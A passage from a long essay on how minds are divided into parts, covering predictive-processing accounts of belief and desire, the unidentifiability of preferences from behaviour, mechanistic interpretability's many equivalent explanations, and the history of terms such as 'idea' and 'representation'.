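The philosopher Colin Klein raised a harder problem, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum set out in detail in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Suppose the woman drinks because she predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. The prediction must resist evidence, or she would conclude from a long thirsty afternoon that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the tap water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change at once. She could instead predict that she drinks water when thirsty unless it is contaminated, but she would need countless other exceptions as well. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she can stop wanting tap water and still believe everything she believed about where the tap is and how water relieves thirst.

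In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press argue that one state can't do both jobs at the same time. When the prediction about the mug has enough weight to move the woman's arm, the signals from her arm have too little weight to show where the arm is. Yet people notice and correct errors while they are still reaching. Yon and colleagues also mention addiction, in which people can want something without liking it, and obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. The evidence from reaching is the most direct, because it concerns the kind of action that the theory explains best.

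Clark answers such worries by saying that the brain adjusts the weights flexibly. On this view, a desire is a prediction of what the person would observe if she had already succeeded, and its weight determines how strongly it drives her. Something must then give the right prediction the right weight at the right time. Junker and colleagues warn that if the person does this herself, choosing the weights that suit her, the theory has explained her actions by assuming an agent who already has aims. This is the homunculus problem again, and to avoid it defenders need a mechanism that sets the weights without relying on what she wants.

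### Turning utilities into probabilities

More recent models of active inference cover planning as well as movement. They give each possible outcome a probability that stands for how much the agent prefers it. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of this probability. To convert utilities into probabilities, we can use

P(outcome) = e^(βu) / (sum of e^(βu) over all outcomes),

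where *u* is the utility of the outcome and β is a scale factor. Suppose getting home dry has a utility of 2 for the woman and getting home wet has a utility of 0. With β = 1, the two terms are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. To convert back, we take logarithms, which gives −0.13 and −2.13. The difference is 2, as before. Both numbers have shifted down by the same amount, but this doesn't matter because utilities have no natural zero.

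The scale factor matters more. With β = 2, the same utilities become probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. We can recover the original utilities only if we know which β produced them. In ordinary utility theory, doubling every utility changes nothing about what a person should choose. In active inference it can change the choice, because the agent also scores each plan by how much it expects to learn. In simplified form,

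score = expected log probability of the outcomes + expected information gained.

(Researchers usually write this with the signs reversed, as a quantity called expected free energy that the agent minimises.)

Suppose the woman has an 80% chance of getting home dry on her usual bus and would learn nothing by taking it. A new route gives her only a 60% chance, but by taking it she would learn whether it is faster, which she thinks is 50% likely. Learning the answer to a question with even odds is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

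| | Usual bus | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only, β = 1 | −0.53 | −0.93 |
| Outcomes and information, β = 1 | −0.53 | −0.23 |
| Outcomes only, β = 2 | −0.82 | −1.62 |
| Outcomes and information, β = 2 | −0.82 | −0.93 |

If only the outcomes count, she takes the usual bus whether β is 1 or 2. If information counts too, she takes the new route when β is 1 and the usual bus when β is 2. So β sets how much comfort she will give up for information. An ordinary utility maximiser also seeks information, but only if it might improve a later choice or if she values knowing for its own sake. Here the 0.69 for information counts even if she is about to move to another city and won't use what she learns.

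### Has the rewriting removed desires?

The example needs two different probabilities of getting home dry, even though the conversion makes a preference look like a belief. The woman thinks she has a 60% chance of getting home dry if she takes the new route, but the probability that represents her preference is 88%. She wouldn't bet on staying dry at odds that imply an 88% chance, and she wouldn't be surprised to get wet. Heavier rain should lower the 60% but leave the 88% unchanged. With only one number, she couldn't want to stay dry while thinking that she will probably get wet.

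"Belief" also has a technical meaning in this literature. Bayesian statisticians may call any probability distribution a belief, whatever its role in the model. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, therefore distinguish a model's mathematical description from its psychological one. The mathematics has no term called "desire", but models of decision-making contain terms for what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it, separate from those for what it takes to be true. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, agree that such models preserve the distinction between beliefs and desires. Friston, the person most associated with the desert landscape, is one of the co-authors.

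In *How We Think* (2025), a Copenhagen dissertation that includes the paper with Bruineberg and Grünbaum, Junker argues that much of the dispute comes from treating two theories as one. The optimistic version is a one-state theory in which the only states are predictions with different weights, and predictions that resist revision drive action. Klein's problem applies to this version. The preference version, which dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, is a two-state theory in which the agent compares the likely results of its plans with the outcomes it prefers.

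Models of the second kind typically have three tables of numbers. One lists the observations to expect in each situation, another how each plan changes the situation, and the third the preferred outcomes. Junker imagines an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. As the agent explores, the first table changes until the agent expects blue everywhere. The third table still favours red, so the agent believes it will see blue but wants to see red.

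Storing beliefs and preferences in separate tables doesn't make them two kinds of state if both change in the same way. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues described an agent that learns its preferences from how often it meets each outcome, much as it learns what to expect. Junker compares it to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti is her favourite. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to seek out obstacles. Such an agent can hardly dislike what it has learned to expect. So the useful test is whether preferences can change without beliefs changing, wherever the model stores them.

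Some researchers still argue that beliefs and desires are one kind of state. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) calls the division between them unnecessary and defines desire as a series of inferences that starts with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how much weight to give particular courses of action. This may be a good account of how desires arise, but a desire could result from inference and still differ from a belief in its effects. Similarly, the woman's intention to catch a bus may result from reasoning without being a belief about buses.

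The one-state view is more plausible for simple movements than for decisions. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the nervous system may not distinguish what is the case from what the animal is aiming for, as long as other levels do. For example, a signal to the spinal cord could specify where the arm should be, and there could be no further fact about whether that signal is a belief or a desire.

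For choices between outcomes, animal experiments favour two states. Robinson and Berridge's rats, for example, approached the salt lever they had been avoiding as soon as their bodies needed salt. They had no new evidence about the lever, and no earlier experience could have taught them that they approach it when they need salt. A defender of the one-state view could reply that the rats had always predicted a normal level of salt in their bodies, and had learned that the lever meant salt. But this explanation needs one prediction that resists evidence and another that changes with it, and these behave very much like a desire and a belief.

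## Can evidence settle which parts a mind has?

The one-state and two-state views can both explain why the rats approached the salt lever, just as take-the-best and a weighted sum can explain the same choices. More data would sometimes decide between rival descriptions, but some rivals make the same predictions about everything an animal or person could ever do.

### What does someone who takes chocolate want?

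Suppose a woman always chooses chocolate over a plain biscuit. The obvious explanation is that she likes chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide such explanations into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns the scores into choices and includes all her biases and mistakes. At least three pairs of reward function and planner fit her choices.

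| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for biscuit | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | chocolate |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | chocolate |
| Indifferent: takes chocolate whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | chocolate |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Such a planner always exists because it can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. Watching the woman for longer wouldn't reveal her reward function, since the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

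Choosing the simplest pair can't show whether the woman loves chocolate or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair contains enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent pair adds little more than a reward of zero to that program, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. Adding two minus signs turns a sensible pair into its anti-rational opposite, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

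They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify exactly how much of each offer came from the digits and how much from liking the product.

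When Armstrong set out the argument informally, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader objected that ordinary observations rule out the absurd pairs. If someone picks up a knife and makes a sandwich when she could have stabbed herself, the objection goes, she has surely shown something about what she wants. Armstrong replied that any particular absurd pair is easy to exclude, but that a huge number remain, and excluding them all would take about as much information as describing her values directly. The sandwich example also assumes that people don't usually choose what they most want to avoid, which is very reasonable but doesn't come from watching people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

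### Pictures or descriptions?

In the 1970s psychologists argued about whether the mind stores visual images as something like pictures or as structured descriptions. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never show which view was right.

One of his examples is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. They took longer when the letter was further from upright. This seems to show that people rotate a mental picture, but the mind could also do the task without one. In the picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the other model, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines,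 their lengths and the angles between them, along with a number for the letter's tilt, and changes that number in small steps. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in either model, so both predict the same answers and response times.

Anderson's general proof works by translation. Let *f* turn each picture into a description without losing any distinction between pictures, and let *f*⁻¹ turn it back. If T is a step in the picture model, the description model can use the step

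T\* = *f* · T · *f*⁻¹,

which means translating the description back into a picture, applying T, and translating the result into a description. Doing this literally would take longer than T, so Anderson has to assume that the imitating system is fast enough to keep up. He points out that there is usually a quicker way, such as changing one number for the tilt.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, because differences in representation can affect performance. This objection is strongest against the assumption about speed. Anderson himself mentions Interlisp, a programming language with grids for spatial data and lists for symbols. Lists can be used in place of grids, but they are much less efficient. If people compared complex pictures as fast as simple ones but slowed down with longer strings of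 words, a one-code theory would have to assume that the mind handles words more slowly than it could. Anderson thinks evidence like this might show whether the mind has one code or several, though not what the codes are like.

So experiments test a representation together with the processes that use it, much as observed choices test an assumed planner and an assumed reward together. But Anderson's argument has limits, because a theorist who must explain many tasks with the same processes, running at the same speeds, can't freely adjust those processes to fit one task.

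### A chip whose parts are known

Anderson thought that direct observation of the brain could in principle settle the question. To test how much such observation might reveal, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers know its parts. Registers store numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns instructions into signals that control the rest. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the processor that let them record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

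They first disabled transistors one at a time, as a crude equivalent of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of a few others stopped only one game. These transistors do small jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that happen to matter for only that game, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

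Recordings of transistor activity were also misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method that sorts transistors by their wiring found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

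Other methods recovered some of the chip's real structure. Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one area of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods found the adder, or showed how transistors make up logic gates and gates make up larger units.

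Jonas and Kording blame this partly on the tasks. Each game uses many parts of the chip at once, and damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single sum. Psychologists have the same trouble when very different tasks activate one brain region. The comparison may be slightly unfair to neuroscience, because a stroke damages a whole area. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger pieces of the chip might roughly separate its functions. Their study is good evidence that common methods can miss real parts even with complete data, but it doesn't show that better experiments would miss them too.

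### Many explanations of one small network

For the chip, researchers had an agreed answer to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would pick out a single answer even if researchers could try every candidate. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Simpler logical steps can be combined in several ways to compute this. For example, a network could check that A or B is true and then that they aren't both true, or it could check for A without B and for B without A.

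One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each of its units does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in this network. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers replace the units' activity on one input with their activity on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

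These numbers exaggerate the problem in one way. If two different circuits can each do the job, the network may just have a backup, as a person has two kidneys. The more worrying results are that the same circuit has several interpretations and that two different algorithms both pass the replacement test. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000.

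Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) generalised this difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can pass the replacement test for any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. Anderson's proof similarly depends mostly on the translation *f*. Most researchers allow only simple translations, for example by assuming that each feature is a direction in the network's activity. That makes the test meaningful, but the result then depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

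Real language models have similar ambiguities. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step only ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often changed the model's answer to that of the first step, which is Simba in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. The full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across the three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Some of the apparent redundancy may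 therefore arise only because a less confident model's answer is easier to change.

### What could break a tie?

Looking inside a mind can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She might want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will win. A program for the first Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, provided they knew which variables stood for the cards and which for Bob's confidence, but working out what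 the variables stand for is most of the difficulty in reading a brain.

Interventions can help, but the result depends on what replaces the original activity. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activity they had on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. They seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the city is, rather than storing facts about capitals, as the zeroing test alone would suggest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing intervention tests as necessary for a valid interpretation, and Yavuz's result shows why passing one is not enough.

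A real part should also be useful in more than one task. The chip's adder does the same job in any program that adds, but finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" doesn't help much in understanding other games. Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer possible explanations, though there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. Yavuz's *Lion King* neurons had similar effects when the riddle was reworded but much weaker effects on other two-step questions, so they are probably not a general component for combining two facts. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers don't usually give explanations of related tasks extra credit for sharing parts. They probably should, because a mistaken explanation is less likely to fit several tasks by luck.

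Predictions about new situations can eliminate other candidates. Suppose the chocolate makes the woman ill. If she takes it because she likes it, she may stop, as rats stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike. If she follows a fixed rule of taking chocolate, she will carry on. A defender of the rule could add an exception for illness, but only after seeing what she did, and the rule would need another exception for the next surprise. The anti-rational explanation is harder to eliminate. An anti-rational hater of chocolate would make the same choices as a rational lover of it, so no prediction about her choices could separate the two explanations.

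### The shortest description

Statisticians can penalise explanations that need too many exceptions. They add the length of the explanation to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and prefer the smallest total. Suppose the woman chose chocolate on 97 days out of 100. A plain list of her choices takes 100 bits, one for each day. If the rule "chooses chocolate" takes 10 bits, and identifying the day of each exception takes 7, the total is 10 + 3 × 7 = 31 bits. Suppose also that all three exceptions came after large lunches, and that we already have a record of her lunches. Adding a part that responds to fullness then shortens the total if we can describe that part in fewer than the 21 bits used to list the exceptions.

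This method can guide a choice of parts, but the answer depends on the language of the description. For example, we can count the logical operations in each of the two ways of computing "exclusive or", using two different languages. One language has AND, OR and NOT. The other has only OR and BUT-NOT, where "A BUT-NOT B" means that A is true and B is false.

| | With AND, OR, NOT | With OR, BUT-NOT |
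|---|---|---|
| A or B, and not both | 4 | 4 |
| A without B, or B without A | 5 | 3 |

Which of the two methods is shorter depends on the language. In the second language, "both" becomes "A BUT-NOT (A BUT-NOT B)". In a language with a single symbol for "exclusive or", the shortest description would be that symbol alone, which would imply nothing about intermediate steps.

One language can always include a dictionary for another, so an explanation's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the dictionary. If one explanation leaves far more of the data unexplained than its rival, enough data will outweigh that difference. But more data will never separate explanations that both fit perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could even invent a language in which the sensible account of a person's wants is a single digit, and that there is no accepted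 definition of a reasonable language.

What the description is meant to cover also matters. A description of Alice's choices doesn't need to mention whether she looks at the cards or at Bob, but a description of how her brain produces those choices does. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method for dividing a network's weights favours simple components, also ask what kind of description ought to be short. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

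### Is there a right answer?

A realist thinks that one explanation can be right even when the evidence doesn't single it out. The chip supports this view, since it had an adder whether or not the neuroscientists' methods could find it. But people designed the chip to have separable parts, and the realist can't assume that the parts of a brain or a trained network are as separable.

Méloux and colleagues describe a more pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the system. Anderson held a similar view. He thought psychologists should try to build one model that fitted all the evidence about imagery, which nobody had yet done, before worrying about equivalent models. He even found the equivalents reassuring, because they give a model more ways to be basically true.

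Pluralists accept several explanations at once. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Pluralism about pictures and descriptions is attractive when every step in one model corresponds to a step in the other, and Anderson agreed that the difference between them then becomes almost meaningless. But when explanations disagree about what a particular unit does, pluralism is less attractive, because another intervention might show that one of them is wrong.

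The chocolate example is awkward for the pragmatist because all three explanations predict the woman's choices equally well, yet a friend choosing her a present needs to know whether she likes chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if any reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing the helper could have done. Evidence from inside her brain might help, just as facial reactions help separate liking from wanting in rats, but someone would still have to argue that a particular reaction is a sign of pleasure.

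## Can one general term cover all the parts of a mind?

Someone explaining why the woman takes the chocolate might mention a desire, a rule, a memory of the last bar and an empty stomach. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to cover everything on such a list with one word, such as "idea", "element" or "representation". A single word is convenient, but a broader term usually gives less information about each thing it covers.

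The Port-Royal Logic, a 1662 textbook by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, distinguishes what a general idea contains from what it covers. The idea of a triangle contains being a figure, having three sides, and having angles that add up to 180 degrees. It covers every triangle. If we add a right angle to the content, the idea covers fewer figures. If we drop the requirement of three sides, it also covers squares and hexagons, but we can no longer infer from it what the angles add up to.

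A broad term can still be informative if the things it covers have a lot in common. "Mammal" covers bats, mice and whales, yet anyone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can infer that it has a four-chambered heart and that females of its species produce milk.

Several words for parts of the mind have become less informative as people applied them to more things. People came to use "module" for almost any working part, Minsky called mindless switches "agents", and some neuroscientists use "prediction" for what others call desire. Machery thinks even "concept" covers several kinds of thing.

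### Two tests for a general term

We can test a general term by checking whether conclusions about some of the things it covers also hold for the others. In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, to show how a term can fail this test. Suppose a chemist measures 50 pieces of jade, finds that each has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, and predicts the same for the next piece. If the 50 pieces were all jadeite and the next is nephrite, the prediction will be wrong, because nephrite's density is about 3.0. The measurements were good evidence only about jadeite. Kim argued that pain could be similar. If it is one physical state in people and a different one in octopuses, we may learn little about octopus pain by studying human pain.

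The term "jade" does support some inferences. Both minerals are tough enough to carve into thin shapes, which is partly why people gave them the same name. Similarly, pain may make both people and octopuses protect a wound. But we learn little from this if protecting wounds is part of what we mean by pain. So a term does well on this test only if it supports conclusions that go beyond its definition.

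Khalidi's account allows more kinds than Kim's. In *Cognitive Kinds*, the opening chapter of his book on cognitive ontology, Khalidi (2023) follows William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought that a good classification lets scientists make true general statements. Khalidi adds that such statements hold because of causes, so he treats a kind as a node in a causal network. The members of a kind can differ in composition, and their shared properties can be a loose cluster. Khalidi also argues that scientists can sort states and processes into kinds, as they do plants and minerals. A term that covered both beliefs and modules could therefore name a kind, but only if beliefs and modules had important causes and effects in common.

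The other test is whether the same questions make sense for everything the term covers. The questions must be fairly specific, since we can ask of anything whether it exists. We can ask how much any piece of jade weighs, but the question makes no sense for Tuesday. Asking it would be what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. His example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. A term that mixes categories invites such mistakes, because people will ask about one item what makes sense only for another.

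### Ideas and perceptions

John Locke used "idea" for whatever occupies a person's mind when she thinks. The word covered the coldness she feels in a piece of ice, her memory of it, and her general notion of a number. Locke wanted a broad term because he was making a general claim, that all ideas come from experience. On his account, people get simple ideas such as cold and yellow from their senses or from noticing their own mental activity, and combine them into complex ideas such as gold.

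The breadth of the term "idea" led to a dispute about triangles. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must not be right-angled, equilateral or of any other particular sort, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied in 1710 that he could form no such idea. If an idea is a mental picture, Berkeley was right, because a picture of a triangle must have particular angles, though the concept TRIANGLE need not specify any. Scholars still disagree about whether Locke thought all ideas were pictures, and it is hard to tell because he used "idea" for both pictures and concepts.

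David Hume complained in 1739 that Locke had stretched the word "idea" too far. Hume's own general term was "perceptions", which he divided into impressions, such as sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. This division supported the prediction that someone blind from birth would have no idea of red. As an exception, Hume noticed that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade.

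"Perception" does less well on the second test. Hume argued that a passion such as anger doesn't copy or stand for anything, so it can't be true or false. A belief, which he thought was a particularly lively idea, can be. So it makes sense to ask whether some perceptions are accurate, but not all of them. Hume's term also leaves out a great deal, because it covers only what a person experiences. A heuristic that someone follows without noticing is neither an impression nor an idea.

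### Counting sensations

Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, hoped to analyse experience into elements, somewhat as chemists analyse compounds. His elements were sensations and simple feelings. In *An Outline of Psychology* (1896), his student Edward Titchener listed more than 44,000 sensations, including 32,820 of sight and 11,600 of hearing, but only four of taste. Oswald Külpe, another student of Wundt's, had earlier counted fewer than 12,000.

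Such totals depend heavily on what counts as one element. Suppose an observer can distinguish 100 hues, each at 20 levels of brightness. She has 2,000 colour sensations if every combination is an element, but only 120 if hues and brightnesses are separate elements. Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem, because a large one may have a single unit for "blue square" instead of separate units for "blue" and "square".

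Titchener's elements also differed in their attributes. He held that a sensation has quality, intensity, duration and clearness, whereas a feeling of pleasantness has no clearness, because it fades when a person tries to attend to it.

The most serious disagreement was over whether people can think without images. In 1901, Karl Marbe at Würzburg had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. They usually judged correctly but could find no sensation or image that made up the judgement. Titchener's observers, given similar tasks, reported faint images and feelings of muscular strain.

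Neither side could prove the other wrong. Titchener trained his observers to avoid the "stimulus error" of describing an object instead of the experience of it. An observer looking at a book, for example, should report patches of colour. To Titchener, someone who reported a bare thought had given its meaning without describing the experience. The Würzburg psychologists could answer that the images reported at Cornell merely accompanied the thought. Nobody else could inspect the experience to see who was right, and the training may have affected what the observers found. By contrast, anyone could check what Helmholtz's theory of three kinds of colour receptor predicted about mixing colours.

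### Rules and facts in Soar and ACT-R

Allen Newell, who had worked with Herbert Simon on problem-solving programs, thought psychologists had studied too many small effects separately. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he called for single theories covering perception, memory, reasoning and action. Agarwal's *How are cognitive systems organised?* quotes his reason: "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell accepted that a mind may have modules or other components, but he wanted a theory to explain what each one contributes and why it is there.

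His own theory was a program called Soar. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of memories and processes in which researchers can build models of particular tasks. Early versions stored all long-term knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. Even a fact was a rule, such as "if the question is the capital of France, answer Paris". This comes close to a mind with only one kind of stored part. But a rule applies only when its condition is met, so a model could not use this one to work out which country Paris is in. Later versions added separate memories for facts and for past events.

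John Anderson's architecture, ACT-R, keeps facts and rules apart. It stores facts as small structures called chunks, such as *3 + 4 = 7*. What the system can do is stored in rules, such as "if the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum". Every chunk has an activation, which affects how easily the system can retrieve it. In simplified form,

activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …),

where each *t* is the number of seconds since the system used the chunk. If it used the chunk 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or −0.51. After another five minutes without use, it is −2.23. A rule has a utility instead, which affects whether the system chooses that rule over others:

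new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility).

In ACT-R, rewards change the utility of a rule. With a learning rate α of 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a utility of 2 to 3.6. Time alone lowers the activation of a chunk (a stored fact) but doesn't change the utility of a rule, so a researcher who discovered how fast facts fade would learn nothing about rules. The theory is unified because it describes how facts and rules work together, not because they are the same sort of thing. A rule triggers the retrieval of a fact, which then allows another rule to apply. The word "chunk" also has a different meaning in Soar, where it refers to a newly learned rule.

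### What does a representation have to do?

"Representation" is a more promising general term, since beliefs, concepts, features and goals all seem to be representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do to count as a representation. He called this the job description challenge. Ward (2026) distinguishes this question from the question of what determines what a state stands for. An answer to the second question doesn't settle the first.

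A street map meets the challenge easily. It helps the woman find a short cut because its layout matches the streets, and a mistake on the map would explain why she ended up in a dead end. Ramsey accepts that many traditional computer models contain something similar, because they solve a problem by working through an internal model of it. The examples in one review of *Representation Reconsidered* are Soar and ACT, the forerunner of ACT-R.

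He is much less happy with what he calls the receptor notion, according to which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists things that would then count as representations, including cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. When an insect bends the hairs on the flytrap's leaf, the hairs trigger the leaf to close. Saying that the hairs also stand for insects adds nothing to this explanation.

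This seems right about the flytrap, but the edge-detecting cells are a harder case. Their signals combine with many others to determine what shape a person sees, so it matters to the rest of the system whether there really is an edge. Ramsey's more recent work with the neuroscientist John Krakauer allows for such differences. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that whether a neural state is a representation should depend partly on how later computations use it.

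States that guide action raise a similar problem. A signal that makes a muscle contract could be a command with content, or only a trigger. Ward argues that such a state is a representation only if it isn't tied to one behaviour. By this standard, the woman's intention to get home probably qualifies, since it can lead her to take the bus, the tram or a taxi, but the signal behind a knee jerk doesn't, because it produces only that movement.

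### How researchers use the word

Scientists may not use "representation" the way philosophers say they should. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to find out. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. They received 736 completed surveys and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

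Each participant read about four imaginary experiments in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures, usually of faces, then rated six descriptions of that response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions treated the response as standing for something (it *represents* the pictures, *is about* them or *identifies* them). Two were causal (it *responds to* or *processes* them), and one was that it *carries information* about them.

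Favela and Machery changed one thing in each of the first three experiments, and in the fourth they asked about mistakes.

- *Scale.* Some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. This made almost no difference to their answers.
- *Specificity.* The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented faces if it responded only to faces. Among neuroscientists the effect was too weak to be sure of.
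- *Function.* Some participants learned that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces. This did not detectably affect whether they called its response a representation.
- *Error.* The area normally responded to faces but once responded to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were mostly unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house, though Favela and Machery had predicted the opposite.

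In each of the first three experiments, participants readily agreed that the brain responded to the pictures, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. The answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average did not come from a split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet the overwhelming majority said yes when asked in the survey whether cognition involves representations.

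Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, because researchers have few commitments about what follows from calling something a representation. They also call it confused, because it doesn't separate representations from natural signs such as tree rings, which can't misrepresent anything. The second conclusion is less secure, because participants may have known what misrepresentation is and wanted more evidence before saying that a brain had made a mistake. When a reader raised this possibility in response to *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024), Favela and Machery conceded that their data could not exclude it.

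Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the survey, makes a different objection. The survey tested whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but a concept can be useful without sorting anything. Engineers sometimes use the mathematics of fluids to study traffic. They would presumably hesitate if a survey asked them whether traffic is a fluid, but their hesitation would not be evidence of how well the mathematics works. The philosopher Frances Egan has a similar view of mental content. In a summary of her book *Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes content as a "gloss" that researchers put on the workings of a mind for particular purposes. If so, "representation" could be useful without naming a kind.

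### Reform, eliminate or tolerate?

Favela and Machery first suggested that scientists could either reform the concept of representation, by agreeing on what a representation must be like, or eliminate it and describe the brain in causal and informational terms. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, offers one possible reform, in which a mental model represents a thing if it supports useful inferences about that thing, even if the model is inaccurate in many ways.

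Machery now doubts that reforms of this sort last. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he says that scientists tend to ignore a philosopher's new definition or soon change it. The philosopher Rosa Cao replies that "temperature" became precise because the people using it gradually improved it. Machery agrees but points out that this took hundreds of years. Favela would prefer to get rid of "representation" altogether.

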